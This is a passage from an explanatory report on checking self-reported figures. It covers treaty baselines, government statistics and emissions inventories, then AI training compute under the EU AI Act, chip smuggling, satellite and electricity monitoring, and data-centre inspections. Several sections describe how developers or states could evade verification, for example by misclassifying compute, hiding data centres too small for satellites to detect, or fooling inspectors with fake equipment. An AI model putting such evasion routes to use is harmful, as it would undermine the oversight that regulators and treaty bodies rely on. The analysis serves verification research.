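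Independent audits work best against false baselines. An auditor can compare a reported 120 tonnes with the plant's fuel purchases, and will probably do so more honestly if the plant neither chooses nor pays the auditor, as in Gujarat. Audits offer little protection against a plant that inflated its baseline by actually emitting 120 tonnes. Outside auditors certified every CDM project's reductions before the project received credits, but their job was to confirm that the plant had destroyed the gas, and it generally had.

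Under the Montreal Protocol, countries can apply to correct baseline errors that were missed at the start, and the committee that reviews compliance asks for supporting documents. At one meeting in 2025, the committee considered ten requests concerning HFC baselines and recommended seven for approval, according to the Ozone Secretariat. At a later meeting it considered four requests. It recommended only Belize's, the one that would lower a baseline, and kept those from Armenia, Mali and Somalia under review. But the system depends on countries coming forward, and few have much reason to look for errors that inflate their baselines, as Belize's did. The secretariat could find more of these errors by comparing every country's reference years with the years just before and after them.

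## Weak administration or deliberate deception in comparisons between countries

When a country's figure turns out to be wrong, as Mali's HFC baseline apparently was, outsiders can rarely tell whether an understaffed office made a mistake or a government meant to mislead them. The difference matters because training can help a weak office but won't stop a government that lies, and penalties may make a weak office stop reporting.

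### Help or penalties

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They blamed most failures on unclear wording, a lack of capacity, and the time that large economic changes take. Any government can comply with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because only governments carry them out, but to cut sulfur dioxide emissions it must pass a law, write detailed regulations and get power companies and drivers to obey them. They also noted that many early reports under the Montreal Protocol were incomplete, which an expert group had blamed on countries' lack of knowledge and technical skill. They therefore favoured technical and financial help over sanctions.

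In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states comply because most treaties require little. They compared states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. The SALT II arms treaty, for example, let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. They also cited economists who thought the Montreal Protocol's early limits mostly confirmed CFC cuts that countries were ready to make anyway.

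Their model shows why more demanding treaties would need penalties. In it, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. As cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment must last longer. Even permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but world trade rules have developed in a similar way. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it far harder for a country to block a ruling against it.

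As evidence of deliberate cheating, Downs and colleagues cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. A navy that can build a cruiser can work out its weight, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the false figure. Two of their other examples are less convincing. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed extra protection against air and submarine attack. The battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

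Neither side can prove its general claim. Chayes and Chayes accepted that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties, and called their view a working assumption. That assumption is more plausible for some reports than for others. Filling in a form takes little work, so a country that imports a few tonnes of refrigerant and doesn't submit one probably lacks staff. A large producer has more reason to falsify its form if an accurate one would reveal a breach that is expensive to end.

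### Who has a reason to reveal a breach

Weak administration and deliberate deception are both easier to test for when someone outside the government has the facts. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) argued that whether outsiders have the facts depends on whether the victims of a breach can notice it and identify who committed it, and on whether their own government wants to protect them.

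In trade, an exporter soon notices an illegal barrier and complains to its government, which has good reason to take up the case. States threatened by a secret nuclear programme can't easily detect it themselves, so they pay inspectors to look. Victims of torture know who harmed them, but the culprit is often their own government, so they depend on campaign groups to publicise the abuse.

Environmental treaties have the weakest sources of outside information. Nobody can notice a CFC leak or trace it to a factory without instruments. Governments want their neighbours to pollute less but also want to protect their industries, so they give treaty bodies little money or power to investigate. Campaign groups provide some of the missing information, as the Environmental Investigation Agency did with CFC-11, but they choose which cases to pursue and don't check every country. Dai therefore doubted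 that environmental treaties could simply copy arms control inspections.

At the International Labour Organization, representatives of workers and employers sit alongside governments on the committee that reviews national reports. A government that exaggerates its labour protections can therefore expect a trade union to contradict it, which should discourage false reports. More than 80 per cent of the reports due have arrived in every year except during the Second World War, though that doesn't measure their accuracy.

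### Signs of error and signs of deceit

The two explanations lead to different predictions, although each prediction can fail.

| | Weak capacity | Deception | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Too high about as often as too low | In the reporter's favour | An office that misses sources always reports too little |
| Pattern of figures | Scattered | Clustered just inside a limit | Those who really comply may also aim just inside it |
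| Effect of training | Errors shrink | Errors remain | Extra attention may also make a cheat more honest |
| Where errors occur | Mostly in states with weak offices | In capable states too | Capable states may use different definitions |

The problem with the first prediction is especially serious. Suppose 100 countries each consume 1,000 tonnes of a chemical, but their reports average 850. Moderate random errors would largely cancel out, so they are unlikely to explain the shortfall. Deceit could explain it, but honest reports would also show 850 tonnes if each country had 20 importers of equal size and its officials knew of only 17.

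A better test is whether the reported figures shift when the reporter's interest changes, as it does when a baseline period ends. A dishonest government might report 1,150 tonnes in the baseline years and 850 later, while an office that misses three importers would report 850 throughout. Mali's low baseline figures went against its interest, which suggests poor records rather than deceit. The test assumes the government was thinking ahead.

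### Economic growth measured against night lights

Growth figures allow a similar test. Governments want the economy to look strong, while a statistics office that misses new businesses will usually report too little growth. If a group of governments systematically overstates growth, missed businesses can't be the reason.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported gross domestic product (GDP) with the light that satellites record at night. Light tends to increase with economic activity, and governments can't easily falsify it. The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Its basic equation was:

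ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(light) + country effect + year effect

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. The country effect allows for lasting differences, such as a large farming sector that uses little light, and the year effect allows for changes common to all countries. The key number is c, because a value above zero means that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies.

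Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, and the estimate was clearly above zero. At that rate, true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. After 20 years, the economy would appear to have grown by 70 per cent when it had really grown by 49 per cent.

Autocracies might also grow in ways that produce less light. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), an earlier draft with fewer countries and somewhat lower estimates, tested this. Differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices did not explain the result. The excess was larger before elections and in years when the economy was weak. It appeared in investment and government spending, whose figures depend on the government's own data, but not in exports, imports or private consumption, which trading partners'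 data or household surveys can help to check.

Eligibility for foreign aid provided a further test. Among poor countries that had qualified for cheap loans and grants from the World Bank's International Development Association, the excess appeared only after their income passed the cut-off for this aid and they no longer had a reason to look poor. Errors by a weak statistical office would be unlikely to change at that point.

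Together these patterns are strong evidence that some autocracies manipulate their figures, but the 35 per cent is an average, so it can't show that any particular country did. Economists disagree about China, for example. The draft's correction reduces China's total growth between 1992 and 2008 from more than 230 per cent to less than 150 per cent. Other researchers have found no manipulation or have concluded that the official figures were too low.

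### Weak statistical offices

Some of the largest errors in GDP figures were underestimates. In 2010 Ghana raised its estimate of GDP by more than 60 per cent after discovering about $13 billion of missed activity. Nigeria raised its estimate by 89 per cent in 2014, to $510 billion, according to The Conversation's *Studying Africa by numbers can be misleading*. The economic historian Morten Jerven, in *The Dismal State of Numbers for Economic Governance in Africa*, attributed both increases to a change of base year. A statistics office measures the whole economy in a base year and then updates each part with whatever data it has, so it can largely miss industries that emerge later. Ghana had been using 1993 as its base year, and Nigeria 1990.

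Poor countries' growth rates also vary more from one data source to another, which is consistent with random error. In *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?*, Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe (2021) blamed limited statistical capacity, outdated methods, scarce price data and large informal economies. According to a summary by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, they found no support for a general distrust of these countries' growth figures. That can be true even if autocracies overstate growth, because poor countries and autocracies only partly overlap.

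An office that can barely produce national accounts may lack the skilled staff to falsify them convincingly. *Averting statistical tragedies*, an opinion article in the Inquirer, cites a database from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that shows no sign of systematic political manipulation in low-income countries' accounts. Middle-income countries looked more suspicious.

Poor countries can gain from looking poorer than they are. In *Does it pay to be poor?*, Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) examined reported income per person around the World Bank's cut-off for cheap loans. In figures from old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas*, they found a pattern consistent with deliberate underreporting, but only among countries that depended on aid. Ordinary omissions would also make reported income too low, but would not be expected to produce a pattern at the cut-off. However,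 the result was sensitive to dropping individual countries, and the pattern was absent from later, revised figures. Detecting deception may therefore require the first version of a report as well as the revised one.

### Does aid improve treaty reports?

Reporting under the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention rose while members were receiving aid or training, which fits the view that help improves reporting. But neither case had a comparison group of countries that received no help. A treaty body could learn more by training a randomly chosen half of its weaker national offices first, then comparing both halves' figures with customs records the next year.

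The effect of aid on reporting also depends on what the aid pays for. Money for trained staff or a customs database gives an office the means to report accurately, but payment for a particular result gives it a reason to misreport. Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman (2015), whose work Martinez cites, compared official statistics from African countries with household surveys. They found signs that governments had exaggerated vaccination rates under an aid programme that paid them according to the rates they reported.

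### Greenhouse gas inventories

Under the UN climate treaty, governments report how much greenhouse gas their countries emit, minus what their forests and other land absorb. In 2021 *The Washington Post* compared the reports of 196 countries with independent scientific estimates. According to Grist, the reported emissions were 8.5 to 13.3 billion tonnes a year too low. The upper figure is almost a quarter of humanity's yearly emissions.

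At least 59 per cent of the gap came from the way countries count land, and much of this can arise without a false measurement. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and its forests absorb 30 million, 10 million because of replanting and 20 million because trees grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide. The government may count all the growth in forests it classes as managed, and report net emissions of 70 million tonnes. A scientist who counts only the effect of replanting will estimate 90 million from the same forest data.

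A government can also choose assumptions that suit it. Malaysia reported that its forests absorb carbon four times as fast as similar forests in neighbouring Indonesia, and used that rate to subtract 73 per cent of its emissions. According to the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, Canada left out about 80 million tonnes from clear-cutting because it assumed that the trees would grow back. Canada has plenty of trained statisticians, so weak administration probably doesn't explain the omission. But a country that states its assumptions openly isn't hiding anything, even if they are too generous, and outsiders can recalculate the total.

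Underreporting of methane and fluorinated gases accounted for the rest of the gap, at most 41 per cent, or about 3.5 to 5.5 billion tonnes. The direction of the error again can't distinguish deception from weak administration, because a government that wants to look clean and an office that misses leaking gas pipes would both report too little. A UN spokesperson blamed differences in the format, scope and timeliness of reports. These differences are probably part of the explanation, since developing countries did not have to report as often or in as much detail as rich ones, but they don't explain every low figure.

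### Governments deceived from below

A national report can also be false because firms or local officials have deceived the government that submits it. This happens in strong states as well as weak ones. Chayes and Chayes noted that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from firms in the United States and West Germany, whose governments had the means and the will to control such exports.

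Local officials may have their own reasons to inflate figures. Sandefur and Glassman found that official school enrolment figures diverged from household surveys after schools began to receive a government grant for each pupil instead of fees from parents. The education ministry paid for the extra pupils, so it had no obvious reason to invent them. In China, provincial officials have exaggerated the growth they report to the national government, according to research that Martinez cites.

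Public scrutiny may make exaggeration harder. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) measured cities' exaggeration partly by subtracting each city's rank for reported GDP from its rank for night light. A city ranked 40th for night light but 25th for GDP would score 15, a sign that its GDP figure might be too high. Exaggeration was lower where social media articles had disclosed specific economic data, but articles about GDP without such data showed no similar association. This is most likely because readers can dispute a number more easily than a general claim that the economy is doing well. But cities with more honest officials may release more data, which could also explain the association.

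To find out who deceived whom, investigators need to know what the central government knew. Internal files can show this, as they did for Soviet whaling. Without such files, investigators can infer it, less certainly, from the government's behaviour. A ministry probably wanted accurate figures if it sends auditors to the provinces and corrects its published totals, and probably didn't if it punishes the auditors. In 1937 the Soviet government had the officials in charge of a population census executed after their results fell short of its expectations.

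Neither training nor international penalties work well on their own when firms deceive their government. Better-trained clerks will still add up the false figures that firms submit, and penalties fall on officials who may not have known about the deception. Outside pressure can make a government investigate, but it then needs inspectors who can act. China had both the pressure and the inspectors after scientists reported the rise in CFC-11, and emissions fell.

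### The tests applied to treaty reports

The table applies these tests to cases from several treaties.

| Case | Whom the error favoured | Other evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ozone reports, early 1990s | Nobody clearly | Mostly developing countries; reporting rose along with aid | Weak capacity |
| Mismatched chemical trade declarations | No consistent side known | Common unit errors and different national rules | Clerical error and differing definitions |
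| CFC-11 from eastern China | Illegal producers and users | Emissions fell after inspections | Firms deceived the government |
| Chinese fish catches | Local officials | Promotions depended on output | Local officials deceived the government |
| Soviet whaling | The state and its fleets | Officials kept the true figures | Deception by the government |
| Syria's chemical weapons | The government | Repeated omissions, admitted only under questioning | Deception by the government |
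| HFC-23 | Plants and their governments | Poor methods at some plants; possible unknown sources | Unresolved |

The conclusions about Soviet whaling and Syria are much firmer than those about the two Chinese cases, because investigators found records or weapons that the governments had left out of their reports. Nobody has published files showing what officials in Beijing knew about CFC-11 or inflated catches. Some officials may have suspected the truth and chosen not to investigate.

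In an unresolved case, a government's response to an offer of help can provide evidence. A government that made honest mistakes has little reason to refuse better instruments or a visit from a technical expert, though it may worry about commercial secrets. If a government accepts help and its figures move towards the independent estimate, poor methods were probably to blame. If the same favourable error remains after several years of help, deceit becomes more likely.

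China's new standard for calculating HFC-23 emissions will allow a test of this kind. Its first full year is 2027, and the Article 7 data for that year are due in September 2028. If reported emissions then rise close to the level scientists infer from atmospheric measurements, and that level stays about the same, the old methods were probably missing much of the gas. If a large gap remains, misreporting or an unknown source becomes the more likely explanation.

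## Self-reported AI computing power and how it could be checked

No treaty requires states to report how much computing power their companies use for AI. The nearest equivalent is a notice that the EU requires from individual developers about a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Developers work out the figure themselves and can estimate it before training starts. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, warns that this link is weakening, partly because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

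### What developers must report

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as one of the most advanced models unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. It must also keep records of the compute and energy used, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see them. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may also cover models a company never releases publicly.

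Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer.

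A 2023 US executive order set a wider rule, requiring companies to report large training runs and any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans but not compute figures. Congress had passed none of its bills on the most advanced AI by early December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

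EU developers must decide which operations to count, as chemical firms do with feedstock. They must include those used to generate private training data, even data they later discard. They can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of an older model whose answers the new one learns from. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 operations on the main training run and 3 × 10^24 on generating data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission. If it classes the data generation as a failed experiment, the total is only 8 × 10^24 and it does not have to. The Commission would need to see the company's internal records to tell which classification was right.

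### Chips owned, chips in use and training compute

Companies publish figures for three quantities that are easy to confuse. Say a company owns 100,000 chips and rents 60,000 of them to others. Of the remaining 40,000, it uses 20,000 to answer customers' questions, 12,000 for experiments and 8,000 to train a new model for 100 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, then:

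training compute = 8,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^25

A regulator who assumed that all 100,000 chips had worked on the model would overestimate its training compute more than twelvefold.

Real companies differ just as much in what they own and what they use. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the capacity they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Roughly half of its compute that year went on serving customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went on experiments rather than final training runs.

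### A consistency check

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware, and a regulator can ask for both figures. Suppose a developer declares a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, trained on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer needs about 2 operations per parameter to process each token and about 4 more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So:

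training compute = 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25

The developer also declares that it ran 20,000 chips for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second:

training compute = 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 6.2 × 10^25

The two results differ by less than 4 per cent. Electricity provides a third figure. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, according to Epoch AI, because it also has to run other equipment and cooling:

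power = 20,000 × 0.7 kW × 2 = 28 MW

Over 90 days, that comes to about 60,000 megawatt-hours. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume about 1 MW per 1,000 chips, which gives 20 MW and 43,000 megawatt-hours. An electricity bill could therefore expose a declaration several times too low, but not one 30 per cent too low.

### What agreement leaves open

When the figures agree, the developer has probably not made an arithmetic mistake or confused its units, as some Beijing firms did in their carbon reports. But the developer supplies all the inputs. Suppose the model above was really trained on 40 trillion tokens over 180 days, and the developer declared only the first half. Both formulas would still give about 6 × 10^25. The electricity records would show heavy use for another 90 days, but serving customers on the same chips could also explain that.

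Honest estimates also vary. Erben and colleagues note that estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and suggest treating a tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold. The declaration alone will not be enough to settle most disputes near the threshold.

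Cloud companies could provide a second source, much as Danish employers do for wages. They already record which customers rent large groups of connected chips, and for how long. These records give an upper limit on a customer's training compute, since the customer may have used the chips for something else. Erben and colleagues also point out that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and that a developer and its cloud provider may belong to the same company. In that case the cloud provider's report would not be an independent check. Google, for example, both develops AI models and owns the chips they run on.

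A regulator could also test a model and estimate its training compute from its performance. That would help identify very capable models with suspiciously low declared compute, but a developer with a more efficient training method would look suspicious too.

### DeepSeek's disputed training run

The best-known dispute over a company's compute figures concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model with 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, at a cost of about $5.6 million. The following month it released R1, a model built on V3. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Some American executives and analysts doubted that so few chips were enough.

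DeepSeek had published enough detail for anyone to check the sum. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

training compute = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Running at top speed, the chips could have done about 10^25 operations in the reported time. They needed to achieve about a third of that speed, which is ordinary. An analyst who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25, six times the chips' maximum, and would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek was lying.

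Much of the disagreement came from comparing different quantities. Critics compared the 2,048 chips DeepSeek had reported with outside estimates that it had around 50,000 available. Both numbers could be right, because DeepSeek's figure covered only the chips used in a single training run. DeepSeek had also stated that its $5.6 million cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The calculation makes DeepSeek's claim plausible but can't confirm it, or show whether the company had other chips that US export rules barred it from buying.

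### Proposals for checking declared and undeclared use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors, which match the older distinction between correctness and completeness. Inspectors must check that declared computing work happened as described, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

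One proposal for checking a known data centre is to account for its chip-hours. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, 300,000 remain unexplained. At 40 per cent of top speed, the chips could perform about 4.3 × 10^23 operations in that time. A secret training run limited to that many hours a month would take almost two years to reach 10^25 operations. But a hundred such sites together could do it in about a week, so inspectors would need to add up the unexplained hours across all of them.

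To verify the declared hours, inspectors could repeat a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also attach devices to the cables to record the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster. The problem of undeclared chips is outside the paper's scope.

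Baker and colleagues think that six largely independent kinds of check could eventually verify an agreement. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could probably evade the technical checks until researchers solve several open problems. Whistleblower schemes could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal staff, and the Soviet whaling crews are a discouraging precedent.

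Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about what governments could do immediately. International inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These measures would rely on physical access instead of technology that doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart also advise tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring. Their conclusions assume that governments strongly want an agreement and let inspectors in.

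Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, combines many of the same measures. Koopmanschap and Barten compared it with seven other proposals and found that it includes inspections of data centres and chip factories, a register of chip locations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and satellite and electricity monitoring. They also found that the eight proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones.

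The table summarises how ready the main methods are.

| Method | What it can check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and trade records | How many chips exist and who bought them | In use | Resale, leasing and smuggling |
| Electricity records | Whether a site could have done the declared work | Partly in use | Cannot separate training from other computing |
| Satellite images | Whether large data centres exist | In use | Unreliable below about 10 MW |
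| Inspectors and cameras | Number and location of declared chips | Possible now | Needs the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Declared and undeclared work | Possible now | Depends on staff being willing to talk |
| Network devices and sensors | What declared chips are doing | Needs research and testing | May be possible to deceive |
| Features built into chips | What chips are doing, or where they are | Needs research and secure new chips | Older chips may lack them |

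*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also supports caution about the last two rows. It finds that international proposals depend on tools, such as reliable meters inside chips, that do not yet exist at the standard a government would need.

### Chip sales and smuggling

Outsiders can estimate the world's stock of AI chips without asking the chips' users. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, estimates how much came from each type of chip, and divides by that chip's price. If a company earns $30 billion from a chip, it has sold a million of them at an average price of $30,000, or 1.2 million at $25,000. Epoch AI compared its results with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025. Nvidia also reports its own revenue, but auditors check the figures and the company could face fraud charges for inflating them.

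Estimates of who has the chips are less certain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its world total by about 5 per cent. Its estimate of the chips that Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. The range for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, is narrower, at 551,000 to 700,000. Unusually, SpaceXAI owned most of the chips it used, which probably made them easier to count.

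Smuggling is the largest known gap in the sales records. US rules bar exports of the most powerful chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the lower end of the range rests on direct evidence. Higher estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

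The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier given a lower estimate, that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a middle estimate of 10 per cent. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and measure different things, but both ranges are too wide to check a government's declaration closely. If China declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents, for example, no one could tell from either study whether it had left out 200,000.

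Customs records would help less with chips than with refrigerants. Mirror statistics would miss chips that a company rents in another country without moving them, and customs codes tend to group AI servers with other computers. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The manufacturer's record of the first sale would not show these later leases and sales.

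US prosecutors have described other routes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarises five prosecutions involving relabelled goods, shipment through Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate. Prosecutors have yet to prove many of these allegations, but together they suggest that a treaty body would have to follow each chip for years after its sale.

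### Electricity returns and satellite images

Since 2024, the EU has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database every year. Many operators did not file in the first round, and the Commission publishes only combined figures, so outsiders can't check one site's return against its electricity supply. The returns could still be useful because sites large enough to train a leading model quickly are well above the threshold. At 1 kilowatt per chip, 500 kilowatts would run about 500 H100s, which would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^25 operations. But no one can tell from a yearly energy total whether a site was training a model, answering questions or storing photographs.

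Satellites can find large undeclared data centres. The clearest sign is cooling equipment, because a data centre needs far more of it than most buildings of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines their descriptions with the time a site would need to reach the EU threshold at 40 per cent of top speed.

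| H100 chips | Power | What a satellite might see | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container | 8 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore train a model above the EU threshold within a year while looking like an ordinary commercial building. Satellites would be much more useful for enforcing a higher limit. The strict limits in published proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and a site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^27. Newer chips would shorten these times.

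Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if someone is actively concealing them. Electricity records would narrow the search only a little, because perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of other buildings use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

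### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors need to confirm that machines are genuine as well as count chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. If the allegation is true, an inspector who only counted boxes would have confirmed a false record. Checking serial numbers against the manufacturer's list and testing a random sample of machines would make such deception harder.

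An AI inspection would also expose more secrets than most chemical inspections. Companies guard their training methods and the parameters of their finished models, and a stolen copy of a model could be worth billions of dollars. Inspectors would learn little of this by counting chips but could learn a great deal by repeating a company's training work. Many proposals therefore depend on equipment that lets an inspector confirm a result without seeing the underlying data.

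Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include challenge inspections of suspected sites. Governments would probably be as reluctant to request them as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been. Routine visits would be easier to start. There are far fewer very large AI data centres than declared chemical plants, so an inspectorate could visit them all every year.

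### Counting chips instead of sampling the air

AI chips have one major advantage over refrigerants. Anybody with modest equipment can make CFC-11, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A treaty body could compare these companies' output with the chips that states declare:

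chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared and verified − chips scrapped

Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough version using Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a named owner and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Researchers could probably trace many of those too, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Epoch AI had located the buildings for just 15 per cent of all the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

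A million chips could perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours, so the number of untraced chips is large enough to matter. But that number is an upper limit on hidden capacity, and most of the chips may be in ordinary company server rooms. In Iraq, missing weapons were mistaken for hidden ones, so a treaty body would need other evidence before concluding that untraced chips are in a secret data centre.

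Even a perfect count of chips would show only how much computing was possible. Air samples exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, but a secret training run adds nothing measurable to the air. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does other work on the same chips. Fisheries researchers have a similar problem when they know how many boats a fleet has but must guess what each one caught. The guess would be much less accurate for AI, because a company can switch its chips within hours from serving customers to training a model.

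Companies' motives also differ from one rule to another. A developer near the EU threshold gains by reporting too little, while a company seeking investment gains by announcing a large stock of chips. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its capacity over time, reporting 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023 and 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI used those figures in its estimate, so the estimate can't serve as an independent check on them.

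If a future treaty limited each country to a share of its past computing power, governments and companies would have the same reason to inflate their baselines as they had with HFCs. Chip makers' delivery records would offer some protection, because buyers could not inflate them afterwards.

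## Self-reported AI training data and how it could be checked

A treaty body could count AI chips because only a few companies make them. But training data, the text, images and other material a model learns from, comes from millions of places, and a developer can copy it while the owner keeps the original. European and Californian laws already require developers to publish some information about their data. Researchers have graded many of these reports for detail, but the grades can't show whether the reports are true.

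### What a report could contain

A full declaration would list each source, how much data came from it, when the developer collected it and under what licence. It would also state whether the data include personal information, copyrighted work or hazardous material, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Suppose a developer declares the following, in trillions of tokens:

| Source | Held | Times used | Trained on |
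|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Licensed books and news | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Computer code | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Customers' conversations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text written by another model | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **17.5** | | **20** |

Both totals are correct, so the form has to specify which one to report. An inspector who knows the model's size and training compute can roughly check the 20 trillion figure, but not the separate rows, because processing a trillion tokens takes the same number of operations whether they come from encyclopedia articles or stolen medical records.

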